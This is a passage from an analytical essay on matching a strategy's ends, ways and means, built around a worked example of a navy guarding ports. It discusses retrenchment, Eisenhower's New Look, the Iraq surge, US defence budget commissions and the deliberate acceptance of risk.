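This worry has two parts, opportunity and reputation. An enemy may attack a port because it sees that the ships have left. Rivals may also conclude that a country that abandons one port would not fight hard for the remaining six, even though each still has its 4 ships. Aspin's warning was mainly about opportunity, and the obvious precaution against that is to retreat from places a rival has little reason to want. Concern about reputation would count against nearly every retreat, even from unimportant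 places.

MacDonald and Parent argue in *Twilight of the Titans* that retrenchment tends not to make declining states "tempting prey". Their earlier figures offer some support. Declining powers were 25 per cent less likely than the average great power to be in a dispute with another state, and war broke out around the time of the change in rank in at most 4 of the 18 cases. If each retreat convinced rivals that their next demand would succeed, one would expect declining powers to face more disputes.

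But the same states were 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute, and a state that starts fewer disputes will be in fewer of them, even if others challenge it as often as before. A rival that gets what it wants through a quiet concession may also leave no dispute to record. The figures are therefore evidence against the prediction that retreat usually leads to war, but they do not show what rivals concluded about the retreating state's resolve.

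Zelikow points to a different danger, which comes after a successful retreat. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia stepped back in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy until its national income was 97 per cent of Britain's. Its leaders also felt they had to back down in several Balkan crises between 1908 and 1913. By 1914 its ministers thought Russia was strong enough to be tough, and its recovery had alarmed Germany. On this account, the retreat was fairly safe, and the trouble came when Russia expanded its ends again.

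### Ends that do not divide

Great powers can usually retrench because their commitments are separable. Britain, for example, could leave one region and still hold the others. But some ends are *thresholds*, worth little or nothing unless they are achieved to a certain level. A bridge that reaches halfway across a river is useless for crossing it, and a state that only partly survives an invasion may no longer be a state.

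Whether the ports can be divided depends on what the navy is protecting them for. Suppose again that each handles a tenth of the country's trade. Suppose also that the country needs 5 working ports to feed itself, and that an invading army could land at any port without a patrol.

| Ports protected | Ships needed | Trade protected | Food supply | Invader kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100% | secure | yes |
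| 6 | 24 | 60% | secure | no |
| 4 | 16 | 40% | fails | no |

Cutting the number of ports from 10 to 6 reduces the gap to zero ships (second row) whatever the navy's end, but the harm done depends on that end. If the end is trade, each port given up reduces the value by the same amount, so 6 ports are worth 60 per cent of 10. If it is food, going from 10 ports to 6 does no harm, but going from 6 to 4 causes hunger. If it is to keep an invader out, the cut to 6 defeats the purpose, because the enemy will land at one of the ports given up.

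Before cutting anything, a planner has to find out where the thresholds are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give similar advice when they tell strategists to learn which outcomes their political leaders consider unacceptable, the "red lines". But a leader's red line may differ from the real threshold. A government might announce that it will never give up a port when five would be enough to feed everyone, or it might accept having four, which is too few, because nobody has checked the grain figures.

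A planner can sometimes keep a threshold end by pursuing it in stages or allowing more time. A town can build its bridge over ten years instead of two if it can manage with the ferry until then. Survival rarely allows this, because a country has to survive while its new ships are being built. The White House puts the nation's "continued survival and safety" first on its list of ends, and no administration could sensibly propose to secure only part of it. When an end like that exceeds the means, the planner has to either find a way of reaching it with fewer ships or obtain more ships.

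## Changing the ways

A better way could protect all 10 ports with the 24 ships the navy already has, as long as it needs only 2.4 ships per port (10 × 2.4 = 24). The number per port need not be whole, because neighbouring ports can share ships. For example, the navy could divide the coast into two groups of five ports and give each group 12 ships. One ship would keep watch at each port, and the other seven would wait at a central anchorage, ready to sail to whichever port raises the alarm.

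The old way kept 4 ships at every port all year, so on most days most of them guarded ports that nobody was attacking. Under the new way, if raiders attack two ports in the same group at once, each port still gets at least 4 ships, because each needs three besides its own lookout and the reserve has seven. A third attack would raise the number needed from six to nine, which is more than the reserve has. The figure of 2.4 therefore holds only if raiders attack no more than two ports in a group at a time and the reserve arrives before the damage is done. If either condition fails, the navy has a gap that it no longer knows about.

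A new way can also repair a "design" gap by connecting existing means to an end they were not serving. If the raiders are sinking merchant ships at sea, the navy can escort convoys instead of guarding harbours. The same 24 ships then protect the country's trade, though the number needed may not fall. Similarly, if the classrooms are damp from the ground up, the parents could set aside their tiles and dig a drain.

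Frank Hoffman of the US National Defense University thinks changing the ways is the most creative part of strategy and the part that books on strategy most often overlook. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy* (2020), he borrows the historian Lawrence Freedman's description of strategy as "the art of creating power". A good way gets more out of a situation than one would expect from counting the forces on each side.

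Intensifying the chosen course of action is a doubtful remedy. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* lists it among several methods for closing a design gap, along with replacing a commander and setting up a new organisation, and gives the American firebombing of Japan in 1945 as an example. But intensifying a way helps only if the way already leads to the end and the planner has been doing too little of it. It also tends to use more means, so closing one gap can open another.

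### Beaufre's five patterns

Planners rarely have to invent a way from nothing. General André Beaufre's *Introduction to Strategy* (published in French in 1963 and in English in 1965) describes five common patterns and the circumstances that suit each. Beaufre had watched France lose in 1940, in Indochina, in Algeria and at Suez, and he blamed these defeats on a lack of suitable strategies.

Suez also illustrates a factor that the stool leaves out, which Beaufre called *freedom of action*. This is the room that the international situation leaves a state to use its means. In 1956 French and British forces were strong enough to seize the canal from Egypt, but they lacked freedom of action, and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union made them give it up. Beaufre made this the central concept of strategy, and War on the Rocks summarises his view of conflict as a struggle in which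 each side tries to keep its own freedom of action.

The table follows *Beaufre, Hart, Clausewitz e os desafios da estratégia nacional* (2016), by the Brazilian army major Barbosa Fett de Magalhães. A dash means that the pattern sets no particular condition.

| Pattern | End | Means | Freedom of action | How the state seeks a result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | modest | powerful | — | the threat of force is enough | nuclear deterrence |
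| Indirect pressure | modest | insufficient | small | political, diplomatic or economic pressure | Soviet proxy wars |
| Successive actions | important | limited | small | threats and pressure, plus limited uses of force | Hitler's annexations before 1939 |
| Long struggle at low intensity | — | too weak to win by arms | large | wearing the enemy out | wars of national liberation |
| Violent conflict | — | powerful | — | a quick military victory | the usual pattern from 1800 to 1945 |

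The third and fourth patterns both suit a state or movement too weak to win outright, and the choice between them depends on its freedom of action. Hitler in the 1930s had to take one territory at a time and stop before the other powers combined against him. A liberation movement that no outside power is able or willing to suppress can fight for decades. A planner who compared only ends and means would have no basis for choosing between the two patterns.

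Most of these ways demand a lot of at least one resource. A long struggle needs little equipment, but it takes years and requires high morale and a united population. A violent conflict needs powerful forces and has to end quickly. Beaufre thought that if victory did not come quickly, the situation would tend to slip out of control and force alone would no longer settle it. A new way often reduces the need for a scarce resource but increases the need for another, which helps only if the planner has plenty of the second.

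Beaufre offered the patterns as examples of common situations and did not claim that the list was complete. They are useful for finding candidate ways, but they don't show that a candidate will work. A long war, for example, works only if the enemy tires first.

### Eisenhower's New Look

President Dwight Eisenhower's "New Look" defence policy is the best-known attempt to keep large commitments at lower cost by changing the way they are met. When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States was fighting in Korea and had promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia. He thought the economy could not sustain that level of military spending for the decades the Cold War might last. He kept the commitments, but the United States would now threaten to answer aggression with nuclear weapons instead of trying to keep enough soldiers to fight the communist powers wherever they might attack.

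Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the reasoning in January 1954. He argued that preparing for every choice the enemy might make required a bit of everything, whereas relying on nuclear retaliation allowed "a selection of military means instead of a multiplication of means". The result would be "more basic security at less cost", a phrase Hoffman also quotes.

National defence spending fell from about $53 billion in fiscal 1953 to about $43 billion in fiscal 1955. Over roughly the same two years the Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers to 1.1 million, and by 1961 it had fewer than 900,000. The administration planned to reduce the Army's divisions from 20 to 14, while the Air Force, which would deliver most of the bombs, kept growing. Some of the saving would have come anyway, because the Korean armistice ended the fighting in July 1953.

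The requirement fell for much the same reason as when the ports shared a reserve. A division stationed in Germany can't defend Korea, but a single fleet of bombers could threaten retaliation for an attack on either. Unlike a squadron of ships, a threat that the enemy believes uses up nothing and remains available for the next crisis.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the standard description of this choice in *Strategies of Containment* (1982). A *symmetrical* response meets a challenge in the place and with the kind of force the opponent has chosen. An *asymmetrical* response shifts to a place or a kind of force where the defender is stronger. Symmetry lets a government answer a small attack with a small force, but the opponent then decides how much the government must spend. Asymmetry keeps spending under the defender's control, but the defender may have to choose between escalating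 and giving way.

General Maxwell Taylor, to whom Lykke later credited his equation, made that drawback the centre of his attack on the New Look. Taylor was the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, and in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) he argued that the policy left American leaders only two options in a crisis, general nuclear war or retreat. He proposed "flexible response", meaning forces suited to each level of conflict. The New Look had cut the Army more than the other services, so Taylor had an interest in this conclusion, but others without that interest shared it. Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that nuclear weapons were losing their power to deter anything except other nuclear weapons. He wrote that an aggressor could act "with impunity" if its aims were limited (quoted in Reid, 2014, *The Legacy of Liddell Hart*).

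The threat was meant to deter challenges large and small, but it did not prevent communist forces in Vietnam from capturing the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu within four months of Dulles's speech. Washington was funding the French war effort, and Eisenhower considered intervening, but he did not use nuclear weapons or send troops.

The threat was more plausible as a response to a large attack, though it became less so each year. Platias and Koliopoulos (2010) argue in *Grand Strategy* that it still deterred after the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities, because its consequences would have been so terrible. But if Soviet armies had invaded Western Europe anyway, an American president would have had little rational reason to carry it out. The way depended on the Soviets never finding out which of these considerations would prevail.

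The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, which is consistent with the threat having worked but also with Soviet leaders never having intended to attack. Hoffman finds a "blurry if not flawed linkage" between the whole policy's causes and effects, and complains that it took too little account of how the adversary might respond. This criticism seems right about small challenges, where the New Look relied on little more than hope that the enemy would be deterred, but it is too harsh about a major war, where the reason the threat should work was simple and at least credible in 1954.

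Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons was not easy to replace. In the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy endorsed Liddell Hart's book and accused Eisenhower of relying on nuclear weapons at the expense of land forces. But Reid cites the historian Saki Dockrill's finding that Kennedy's administration did not greatly increase the land forces it inherited. Either Kennedy was unwilling to pay for the soldiers that a symmetrical response required, or Eisenhower's land forces had been more adequate than Kennedy claimed.

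### Affordable ways and their explanations

A shortage of means pushes planners towards ways that their means can support, but those ways may not achieve the end. Donald Kagan argues that Pericles made this mistake when he devised Athens' plan of walls and coastal raids for the war with Sparta that began in 431 BC. Athens had a superb navy but an army that could not face the Spartans in open battle, so it avoided the land war that, in Kagan's view, victory required. Kagan, quoted in *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, calls the plan "a form of wishful thinking that failed".

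Pericles did explain how his way would work. He expected the Spartans to tire of burning fields to no effect. So Kagan's real complaint is that the explanation was wrong, and many readers of Thucydides have disagreed with Kagan. Thucydides, who was the war's first historian and served in it as a general, thought that Pericles had judged the city's resources correctly and that Athens lost because his successors abandoned his advice and attempted new conquests. Platias and Koliopoulos draw a broader lesson from Thucydides, that a strategy that relies mainly on something other than battle can also win.

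The course of the war supports neither side completely. Sparta made peace in 421 BC, ten years after the war began, which is roughly what Pericles had promised. But it had first asked for terms in 425, after the Athenians fortified a position on Spartan territory and trapped a force of Spartan soldiers. That operation was bolder than the coastal raids Pericles had planned. A plague also killed a large part of the Athenian population during the war, including Pericles, and no account of his strategy can separate its effects from those of the plague.

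Harry Summers, a retired US Army colonel, made a similar argument about Vietnam in *On Strategy* (1982). He held that North Vietnam was the source of the war and the guerrillas in the South were a symptom. Their campaign let North Vietnam use few resources to gain time and wear down a stronger enemy. The United States concentrated on counterinsurgency, a way that could succeed against the guerrillas without ending the war.

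The Vietnam War was expensive, so it is an awkward example of a way chosen to save money. But fighting in the South seemed less dangerous than going after North Vietnam more directly, which risked bringing in China, as the advance into North Korea had done in 1950. Andrew Krepinevich, also an army officer, reached the opposite conclusion from Summers in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He argued that the Army paid too little attention to counterinsurgency and fought the kind of conventional war it preferred, relying on attrition. Summers and Krepinevich agree that the way did not suit the end, but disagree about which way would have.

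Such disputes are hard to settle afterwards because each side bases its case on a hypothetical war. Planners have the advantage that they can write down their explanation before the event and then see whether it proves correct.

### A causal test for a new way

A planner who proposes a new way should be able to explain what will cause the result and what evidence would show that the way is failing. Hoffman offers a good form for the causal explanation. He treats a strategy as an untested hypothesis that if we do this, then that will follow, for this reason. He would have planners ask, "How and why does this work?"

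Jeffrey Meiser, whom Hoffman quotes, goes further and defines strategy itself as a "theory of success". He argues that this definition forces strategists to say how they expect to cause the outcome they want, which exposes their assumptions.

The explanation usually needs a middle step, which Milevski (2020), in *Enunciating Strategy*, calls the effect. This is what the forces directly bring about, as distinct from the political end. Destroying an enemy army is an effect. The planner still has to explain why the enemy's government would then give in, since generals have destroyed enemy armies without ending the war. In the ports example, the effect is that 4 ships meet a raider before it reaches the harbour, and the end is that trade keeps moving.

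Milevski recommends listing the conditions a strategy depends on, because the list also shows how the strategy could fail. He argues that Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War might have succeeded, but only if it did not provoke the United States into joining the war. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 depended on the Soviet army being as small as German leaders assumed. In both cases, the leaders either ignored contrary evidence or endangered the condition they needed.

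Applied to the cases so far, the test gives something like this:

| Way | What is meant to cause the result | Evidence that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reserve for the ports | lookouts give warning and the reserve arrives in time | late arrivals in exercises; raids on three ports in a group at once |
| Pericles' defence of Athens | Sparta sees that it can't hurt Athens and tires of trying | Spartan armies keep returning; the Athenian treasury runs down first |
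| The New Look | Soviet leaders believe an attack would bring nuclear retaliation | limited attacks that go unanswered; allies who stop trusting the promise |

The navy can check its entries before the first raid by sounding an alarm and timing the ships. Pericles could have judged his only over several summers, while Athens spent its silver. The New Look is the hardest to check. Milevski remarks that deterrence differs from other effects because a state can destroy an enemy's army by fighting well, but only the enemy can decide to be deterred. The United States might have learned from an invasion that Soviet leaders had stopped believing its threat.

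When evidence comes slowly, it helps to decide in advance what would count as failure and when to check for it. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* credits the American Moon landing programme with reducing its design risk by assessing progress periodically. A navy might decide that if the reserve arrives late in more than one exercise out of ten, it will stop counting on 2.4 ships per port. Without such a rule, the people who chose the way will find a reason to excuse each late arrival, especially if the alternative is sixteen ships they can't afford.

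*Successful Strategies*, a collection of historical cases that Hoffman cites, suggests that strategic failure is "perhaps more likely" to come from a mistaken theory of success than from overextension. The editors offer this as a judgement, without a count of cases. If they are right, the sawn-off resources leg in Lykke's drawing directs attention to the less common cause of failure.

Hoffman still considers Meiser's emphasis on ways as faulty as the older habit of thinking only about resources, since any way eventually needs people and equipment to carry it out. According to ERPIC's *The Wonderful Trinity in a Globalized World* (2017), a strategist who can't obtain the means for the preferred way in time must first look for another way, and if no combination of ways and means will work, the objective is out of reach. The navy might time its reserve and find that it takes two days to reach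 ports that a raider can burn in one. If no other pattern works either, the navy again needs 40 ships.

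## Adding means, or accepting the gap

If the navy with 24 ships obtained 16 more, it could keep its promise to all 10 ports and still station 4 ships at each. Adding means leaves the ends and ways unchanged, so nobody has to withdraw a promise or learn a new method. But the ships cost money and take time to build. If the government never gets them and leaves the promise in place, it has accepted the gap, whether or not anyone decided to.

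### Where new means come from

*Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* lists places where planners have found extra resources, but does not compare how long they take or what they cost. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Source | How soon it helps | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | after a vote, plus the time to build and train | higher taxes or less of other public spending | US rearmament from 1950 |
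| Borrowed money | the money comes quickly, the equipment no sooner | interest, and tighter budgets later | the Iraq war after 2003 |
| Reallocation | weeks or months, if the forces already exist | a new gap wherever the forces came from | the Iraq war again |
| Allies | months of negotiation | a share in deciding the ends and ways | the 1991 Gulf War |
| Emergency stocks | days | less for the next emergency | US munitions in the Middle East after October 2023 |
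| Seed capital | at once | lower production later | Japan in the Second World War |
| The objective itself | once the force holds part of it | local hostility, and dependence on early success | the German army on the Eastern Front |

"Seed capital" means whatever an economy needs to go on producing, like the corn a farmer keeps for sowing. The last source, the objective itself, covers armies that live off the land they invade. The article calls such a force "self-sufficient", but that term understates what the German army did in the Soviet Union. It took food from people who then starved, and made enemies across the territory it needed to hold.

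The quick sources mostly move existing means around or use them up. Only a larger budget, a loan or an ally is likely to give the navy 16 ships it can keep, and borrowing money does not shorten the time a shipyard needs to build a ship.

Governments often hope to find the money through efficiency savings instead. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), a bipartisan panel that reviewed American defence plans for Congress, concluded that no feasible set of reforms would save enough money, or save it soon enough, to pay for what it recommended. It found that the Pentagon had recently proposed savings of about $5 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of its budget, and that Congress often approved less.

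Money can also come late, even when legislators are willing to approve it. The Pentagon began 14 of the 15 fiscal years from 2010 to 2024 under a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding. The stopgaps lasted an average of 120 days a year. They typically forbid new programmes and faster production, both of which a country needs when it is trying to add means.

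### Sixteen ships that arrive late

Suppose the navy orders its 16 ships today. The shipyard takes three years to deliver the first 4 and then delivers 4 more each year.

| Year | Ships | Gap | Ports with a full patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

The remedy closes the gap in year 7. Before then, four ports go without a full patrol for three years, then three, two and one for a year each, for a total of 18 port-years of exposure. If parliament takes an extra year to approve the order, the total rises to 22. Raiders who know the shipyard's schedule have a reason to attack early, and they may build more ships of their own.

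The existing fleet is also ageing. If one of the original 24 ships wears out each year, the navy will start year 7 with 34 ships, still 6 short even after receiving every ship it ordered.

Adding means therefore usually requires another remedy in the meantime. Until the new ships arrive, the navy could pool its ships in shared reserves or withdraw its promise to four ports. If it does neither, it accepts a six-year gap, even though it has ordered enough ships to close it.

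### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The United States more than quadrupled its defence budget in the two years after 1950, but it took a war to persuade the president. After the Soviet Union acquired an atomic bomb, Harry Truman ordered a review in January 1950 of the country's objectives and their effect on its strategic plans. Paul Nitze of the State Department oversaw the drafting of the resulting seventy-page paper, NSC-68, which called for a rapid military build-up but did not estimate the cost. At the time, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*, the administration was requesting less than $13 billion for the armed services.

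Truman received the paper on 7 April and did not adopt it. *America’s Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, relates that he approved it only after North Korea invaded the South in June and he decided to intervene. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* gives the defence budgets, excluding foreign aid:

| Year | Defence budget |
|---|---|
| 1950 | $13 billion |
| 1951 | $48 billion |
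| 1952 | $60 billion |
| 1953 | $47 billion |

The administration also brought forward the date for completing the build-up from mid-1954 to mid-1952. Much of the money was for the defence of Europe and for a nuclear strike force, including a new long-range bomber, the B-52. Despite this urgency, the B-52 entered service only in 1955, two years after the fighting in Korea stopped.

Part of the increase outlasted the war. The National Park Service, in its account of Cold War defence, puts later spending on American forces at roughly $34 billion to $38 billion a year, more than two and a half times the 1950 figure. NSC-68 had described the gap and the remedy before the war began, but for more than two months the United States kept its ends without funding the means to achieve them. A planner who needs a similar shock to obtain means may get them only after the attack they were supposed to prevent.

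### Paul Kennedy's warning

Adding means for too long can also weaken a country. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that military power depends in the long run on wealth, and that great powers tend to take on more commitments than they can afford to defend. He called this "imperial overstretch". *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* quotes his argument that the benefits of conquests and wars "may be outweighed by the great expense of it all" if a state spends too much on them.

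The damage comes from slower economic growth. Suppose a build-up diverts so much investment that an economy grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3. After 25 years it will be about 22 per cent smaller than it would have been. The same share of national income will then pay for 22 per cent less defence, so closing the gap now will create another for later governments.

Planners can't work out from Kennedy's argument how much military spending is too much. The American defence budget was 16.9 per cent of GDP in 1952 and, according to the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, never fell below 4.9 per cent during the Cold War, yet the economy kept growing. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after devoting a much larger share of its economy to the military, four years after many of Kennedy's readers had taken the United States to be the next power in decline. American defence now takes about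 3 per cent of GDP, so the more plausible worry is debt. The commission called the growing deficit a risk to national security and wanted any increase in defence spending to be accompanied by changes to entitlement programmes and new taxes; during the Cold War, the top rate of income tax was above 70 per cent.

### More troops or better methods in Iraq

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he would send about 30,000 more soldiers to Iraq, where a civil war was killing more than 1,500 civilians a month. The new commander, General David Petraeus, also changed how the troops fought. He moved them from large fortified bases to small posts, where they patrolled on foot and protected Iraqi civilians directly. Civilian deaths fell to around 500 a month by December. This "surge" added means and changed ways at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the deaths.

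In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) compared four possible explanations for the fall in violence. The first is that the surge was enough by itself. The second is that the reduction came from the Anbar Awakening alone, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and took American pay as "Sons of Iraq". The third is that sectarian killing died down once the two sides no longer lived among each other. The fourth is that the surge and the Awakening reduced violence only in combination.

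The researchers had military records of 193,264 violent incidents from 2004 to 2008, and they interviewed 70 coalition officers. In the 38 areas where they could establish when the Sons of Iraq had formed, they measured how fast violence was changing in the three months before and the three months after, as a percentage of the area's worst month. If the surge was sufficient, violence should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq formed.

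In 24 of the 38 areas the trend improved afterwards. Across all 38, the average monthly fall in violence increased from 2.5 percentage points to 5.8. The evidence clearly favoured the surge alone as the explanation in only three areas, and was ambiguous in the other eleven. Had violence continued to fall at the earlier rate, then by July 2008, when the last surge brigade left, it would have been no lower than in mid-2006.

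Violence was falling across much of Iraq by late 2007, so a before-and-after comparison would tend to show improvement whatever the Sons of Iraq did. The researchers got similar results with intervals from one month to twelve, and found that declines in these areas generally slowed over time. These findings make it less likely that the results only reflect a trend, but they don't rule out another cause that affected many areas at once.

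Earlier defections are better evidence about means and ways. Sunni groups tried to change sides four times between 2004 and early 2006 and failed each time, in at least three cases mainly because they could not withstand al-Qaeda's counterattacks. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive, killing seventy people, and by the end of the month it had killed almost half the founding elders of one movement. During the last two attempts the United States had 150,000 to 155,000 troops in Iraq, more than its usual 135,000 to 140,000. The first lasting attempt began in Ramadi in the autumn of 2006, before the reinforcements came, with the support of an American colonel who was already using methods like Petraeus's.

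Large numbers of troops could sometimes reduce violence without the help of defectors. In parts of Diyala province, roughly 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops did so sharply without any Sons of Iraq. But troop density there was more than three times the national average at the height of the surge, and the coalition could not have sustained that across the country.

The surge was a modest reinforcement nationally. The US counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 troops for every 1,000 civilians, or about 600,000 for Iraq. Before the surge there were 155,000 foreign and 323,000 Iraqi troops and police. The 30,000 Americans and another 37,000 Iraqis raised the total from 478,000 to 545,000, still 55,000 short. Biddle and colleagues doubt the manual's ratio, and the Iraqi forces were far from proficient. Even so, the calculation shows why the Sons of Iraq mattered. They numbered 100,000 by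 the end of 2007 and cost $300 a month each. Many were former insurgents who knew where their old comrades hid bombs. Recruiting them added means and reduced the number of troops needed, because there were fewer people to fight.

Minkov and Tikuisis read the incident data differently in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, finding that violence had generally peaked before the surge and looking to causes already at work before Bush announced it. If they are right, neither the extra troops nor the theatre-wide change of method started the decline, though both may have deepened it. Biddle and colleagues date the fall in total incidents to May 2007 and report that violence was still rising in half their areas when the Sons of Iraq formed. Yet across all 38 areas, violence at that point averaged 97 per cent of its late-2006 level. That could mean the surge had so far achieved little, or that violence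 had already levelled off.

Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US “Surge” in Iraq?* gives more weight to the Shiite victory in the civil war. Biddle and colleagues counter that Shiite militias had taken only part of Sunni Baghdad by mid-2007 and had much left to conquer.

None of this isolates the effect of the extra soldiers. Biddle and colleagues conclude only that the reinforcements, the new methods or both were necessary. The Ramadi experiment suggests that the methods mattered first and that the additional brigades helped spread them. Planners would therefore probably be wrong to treat the surge simply as a case of sending more troops. In 2012 the researchers also warned against expecting the same result in Afghanistan, where no comparable movement had changed sides.

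### When the means do not come

A government may keep its ends and ways even when it is refused new means. Two commissions appointed by Congress have said that the United States is in this position.

The National Defense Strategy Commission's *Providing for the Common Defense* (2018) judged the United States "very near the point of strategic insolvency", with its means badly mismatched with its ends. The Pentagon wanted to be able to defeat one major power while deterring other enemies. The commissioners doubted that it could, and thought it unrealistic to expect internal reforms to free up enough money. They recommended that the defence budget grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, which would make it 16 to 28 per cent larger after five years. They also objected that the Pentagon's talk of "accepting risk" in less important regions was imprecise. They wrote that if Congress did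 less than they advised, it would be making "an implicit decision" to leave the country without the defence it deserved.

The commissioners wrote of "insolvency" without calculating what the strategy would cost. They took their growth rate from testimony that defence leaders gave in 2017, before the strategy was complete, and called that rate "more illustrative than definitive". They may well have been right that there was a gap, but Congress still had no figure for the strategy's cost by which to judge when the gap had closed.

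The Commission on the National Defense Strategy reported in July 2024 that the situation had worsened and that many of the earlier recommendations had not been adopted. The budget had grown by 6.1 per cent above inflation in fiscal 2023 but had not consistently followed the recommended path. The commissioners judged the United States unprepared for a global war. They asked Congress for an immediate supplementary budget, an end to the spending caps it passed in 2023, and real growth of at least 3 to 5 per cent in fiscal 2025. From fiscal 2027, they wanted spending to move towards a Cold War scale of effort.

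They also enlarged the ends. They argued that American forces should prepare for simultaneous conflicts in several regions, with allies contributing, because China and Russia had become partners. That may be a sensible reading of the threat, but it increases the means required, so some of the gap they identified came from their own proposal. They were also not entirely independent of the 2018 commission, since four of the eight members had served on it. One of the four, General Jack Keane, had helped to develop the Iraq surge, and in February 2026 he received a seat on another commission.

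Congress did not provide the steady growth that either panel wanted. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal 2025 was the first year that the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution. The president's request for fiscal 2026 kept growth in regular defence spending below inflation and relied on one-time money for any real growth. The committee says operations in 2026 then showed how thin American munitions stocks were.

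President Trump's request for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027 was partly meant to refill stockpiles that the war with Iran had depleted. Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. Republicans doubted they could pass a separate $350 billion increase, and a stopgap was funding the Pentagon until 11 December. The Senate committee recommended $1,072.7 billion, which it calls the largest annual sum in real terms, though only 3.22 per cent of GDP. Reaching 4.9 per cent, the lowest share of the Cold War, would take about $1.6 trillion, more than Trump requested.

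In this history, presidents kept the commitments, Congress voted part of the money, and each could blame the other for the difference. The United States accepted the gap without anyone announcing it. Accepting a gap this way is comfortable because no one has to vote for it and no official has to explain it.

### Accepting a gap on purpose

Eisenhower deliberately accepted a risk in the week before D-Day. On 29 May 1944 his air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, warned him in writing that the Allies could lose up to half the paratroopers and a third of the gliders in the planned airborne landings. The next day Leigh-Mallory raised his estimate of glider losses to 70 per cent. Eisenhower told his commanders to look for anything that might reduce the danger, but he kept the operation. Without it, the Germans could have counterattacked at Utah beach, and a defeat there would have exposed the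 other beaches in turn.

The army officer Mike Shekleton recounts this in The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Articulation and Options in War* as an example of weighing a risk properly. The losses were much lighter than Leigh-Mallory feared. But the decision would have been just as deliberate if Leigh-Mallory had been right, because Eisenhower knew what he might lose and why he was willing to accept that loss.

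Shekleton objects to the usual practice of labelling risks "high" or "moderate", as the Joint Staff did when it considered a second war during the Kosovo campaign. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent once found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Shekleton would have planners state an option's possible outcomes separately for time, troops, casualties, money, escalation and the ends themselves. He praises General Martin Dempsey's 2013 letter to the Senate about Syria, which gave politicians specific estimates to weigh rather than a label. Dempsey wrote that seizing the country's chemical weapons would require thousands of troops, might cost more than $1 billion a month, and would still secure only some of the weapons.

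A deliberate acceptance should also specify what would make the government reconsider. Eisenhower had little use for this, since he could not recall the paratroopers once they had jumped, but a gap that lasts for years gives a government many chances to change its mind. Here is how the navy might handle its six-year wait for ships:

| | Deliberate acceptance | Acceptance by default |
|---|---|---|
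| Who accepts | the minister, in a signed decision | nobody; the admiral makes do |
| What could fail | raiders burn one of four named ports, which together handle 40 per cent of trade | "moderate risk" at all ten ports |
| Why accept it | the other six ports can feed the country | no reason given |
| What triggers a review | two raids in a year, or a shipyard delay of six months | a disaster |
| What happens then | the navy switches to shared reserves, or the minister gives up some ports | an inquiry |

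In the right-hand column, the navy still has its 24 ships but has probably spread them two or three to a port so that every town can see some. Each port then looks protected, but none has the 4 ships it needs. Residents can't prepare because nobody has told them about the shortfall, whereas the four towns in the left-hand column at least know that they should move their grain.

Accepting a gap by default also tends to pass the danger down to people who have no say in it. The Strategy Bridge describes how the US Air Force, short of fighter pilots, proposed shortening their training to produce them faster. Front-line squadrons would then have received less skilled pilots and taken on the risk that the training system had avoided.

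A government that accepts a risk in writing may not keep to that decision. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy treated the Middle East as a region where the United States would accept risk. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and the Houthis began firing on forces in the Red Sea, Washington sent more forces to the region and used up munitions that the Commission on the National Defense Strategy considered already too scarce for a major war. Washington had not decided how much harm it would tolerate in the region before taking means from elsewhere.

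## Opponents who change what a strategy requires

The figure of 4 ships per port depends on the raiders as much as on the navy. Suppose the navy now promises to protect only 6 ports and covers them exactly with its 24 ships. The raiders then build a stronger fleet, and keeping them out of a port now takes 6 ships. The requirement rises to 6 × 6 = 36, and the navy is 12 ships short, although its end, way and means have not changed. A planner who checked only the navy's own plan would still find the three in balance.

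Storms and rotten hulls also raise a requirement, but they don't respond to the remedy. Raiders can. If the navy orders 12 ships, they can watch the shipyard and order more of their own. Let r be the number of ships by which they raise the requirement for each ship the navy adds. To close the gap, the navy has to build x ships, where

24 + x = 36 + rx, so x = 12 / (1 − r)

| Raiders' response (r) | Ships the navy must add | Final fleet |
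|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 72 |
| 1 or more | no number is enough | — |

If r is 0.75, the navy has to triple its fleet to close a gap that looked like 12 ships. It can't work out r from its own accounts, because r depends on what the raiders want and can afford.

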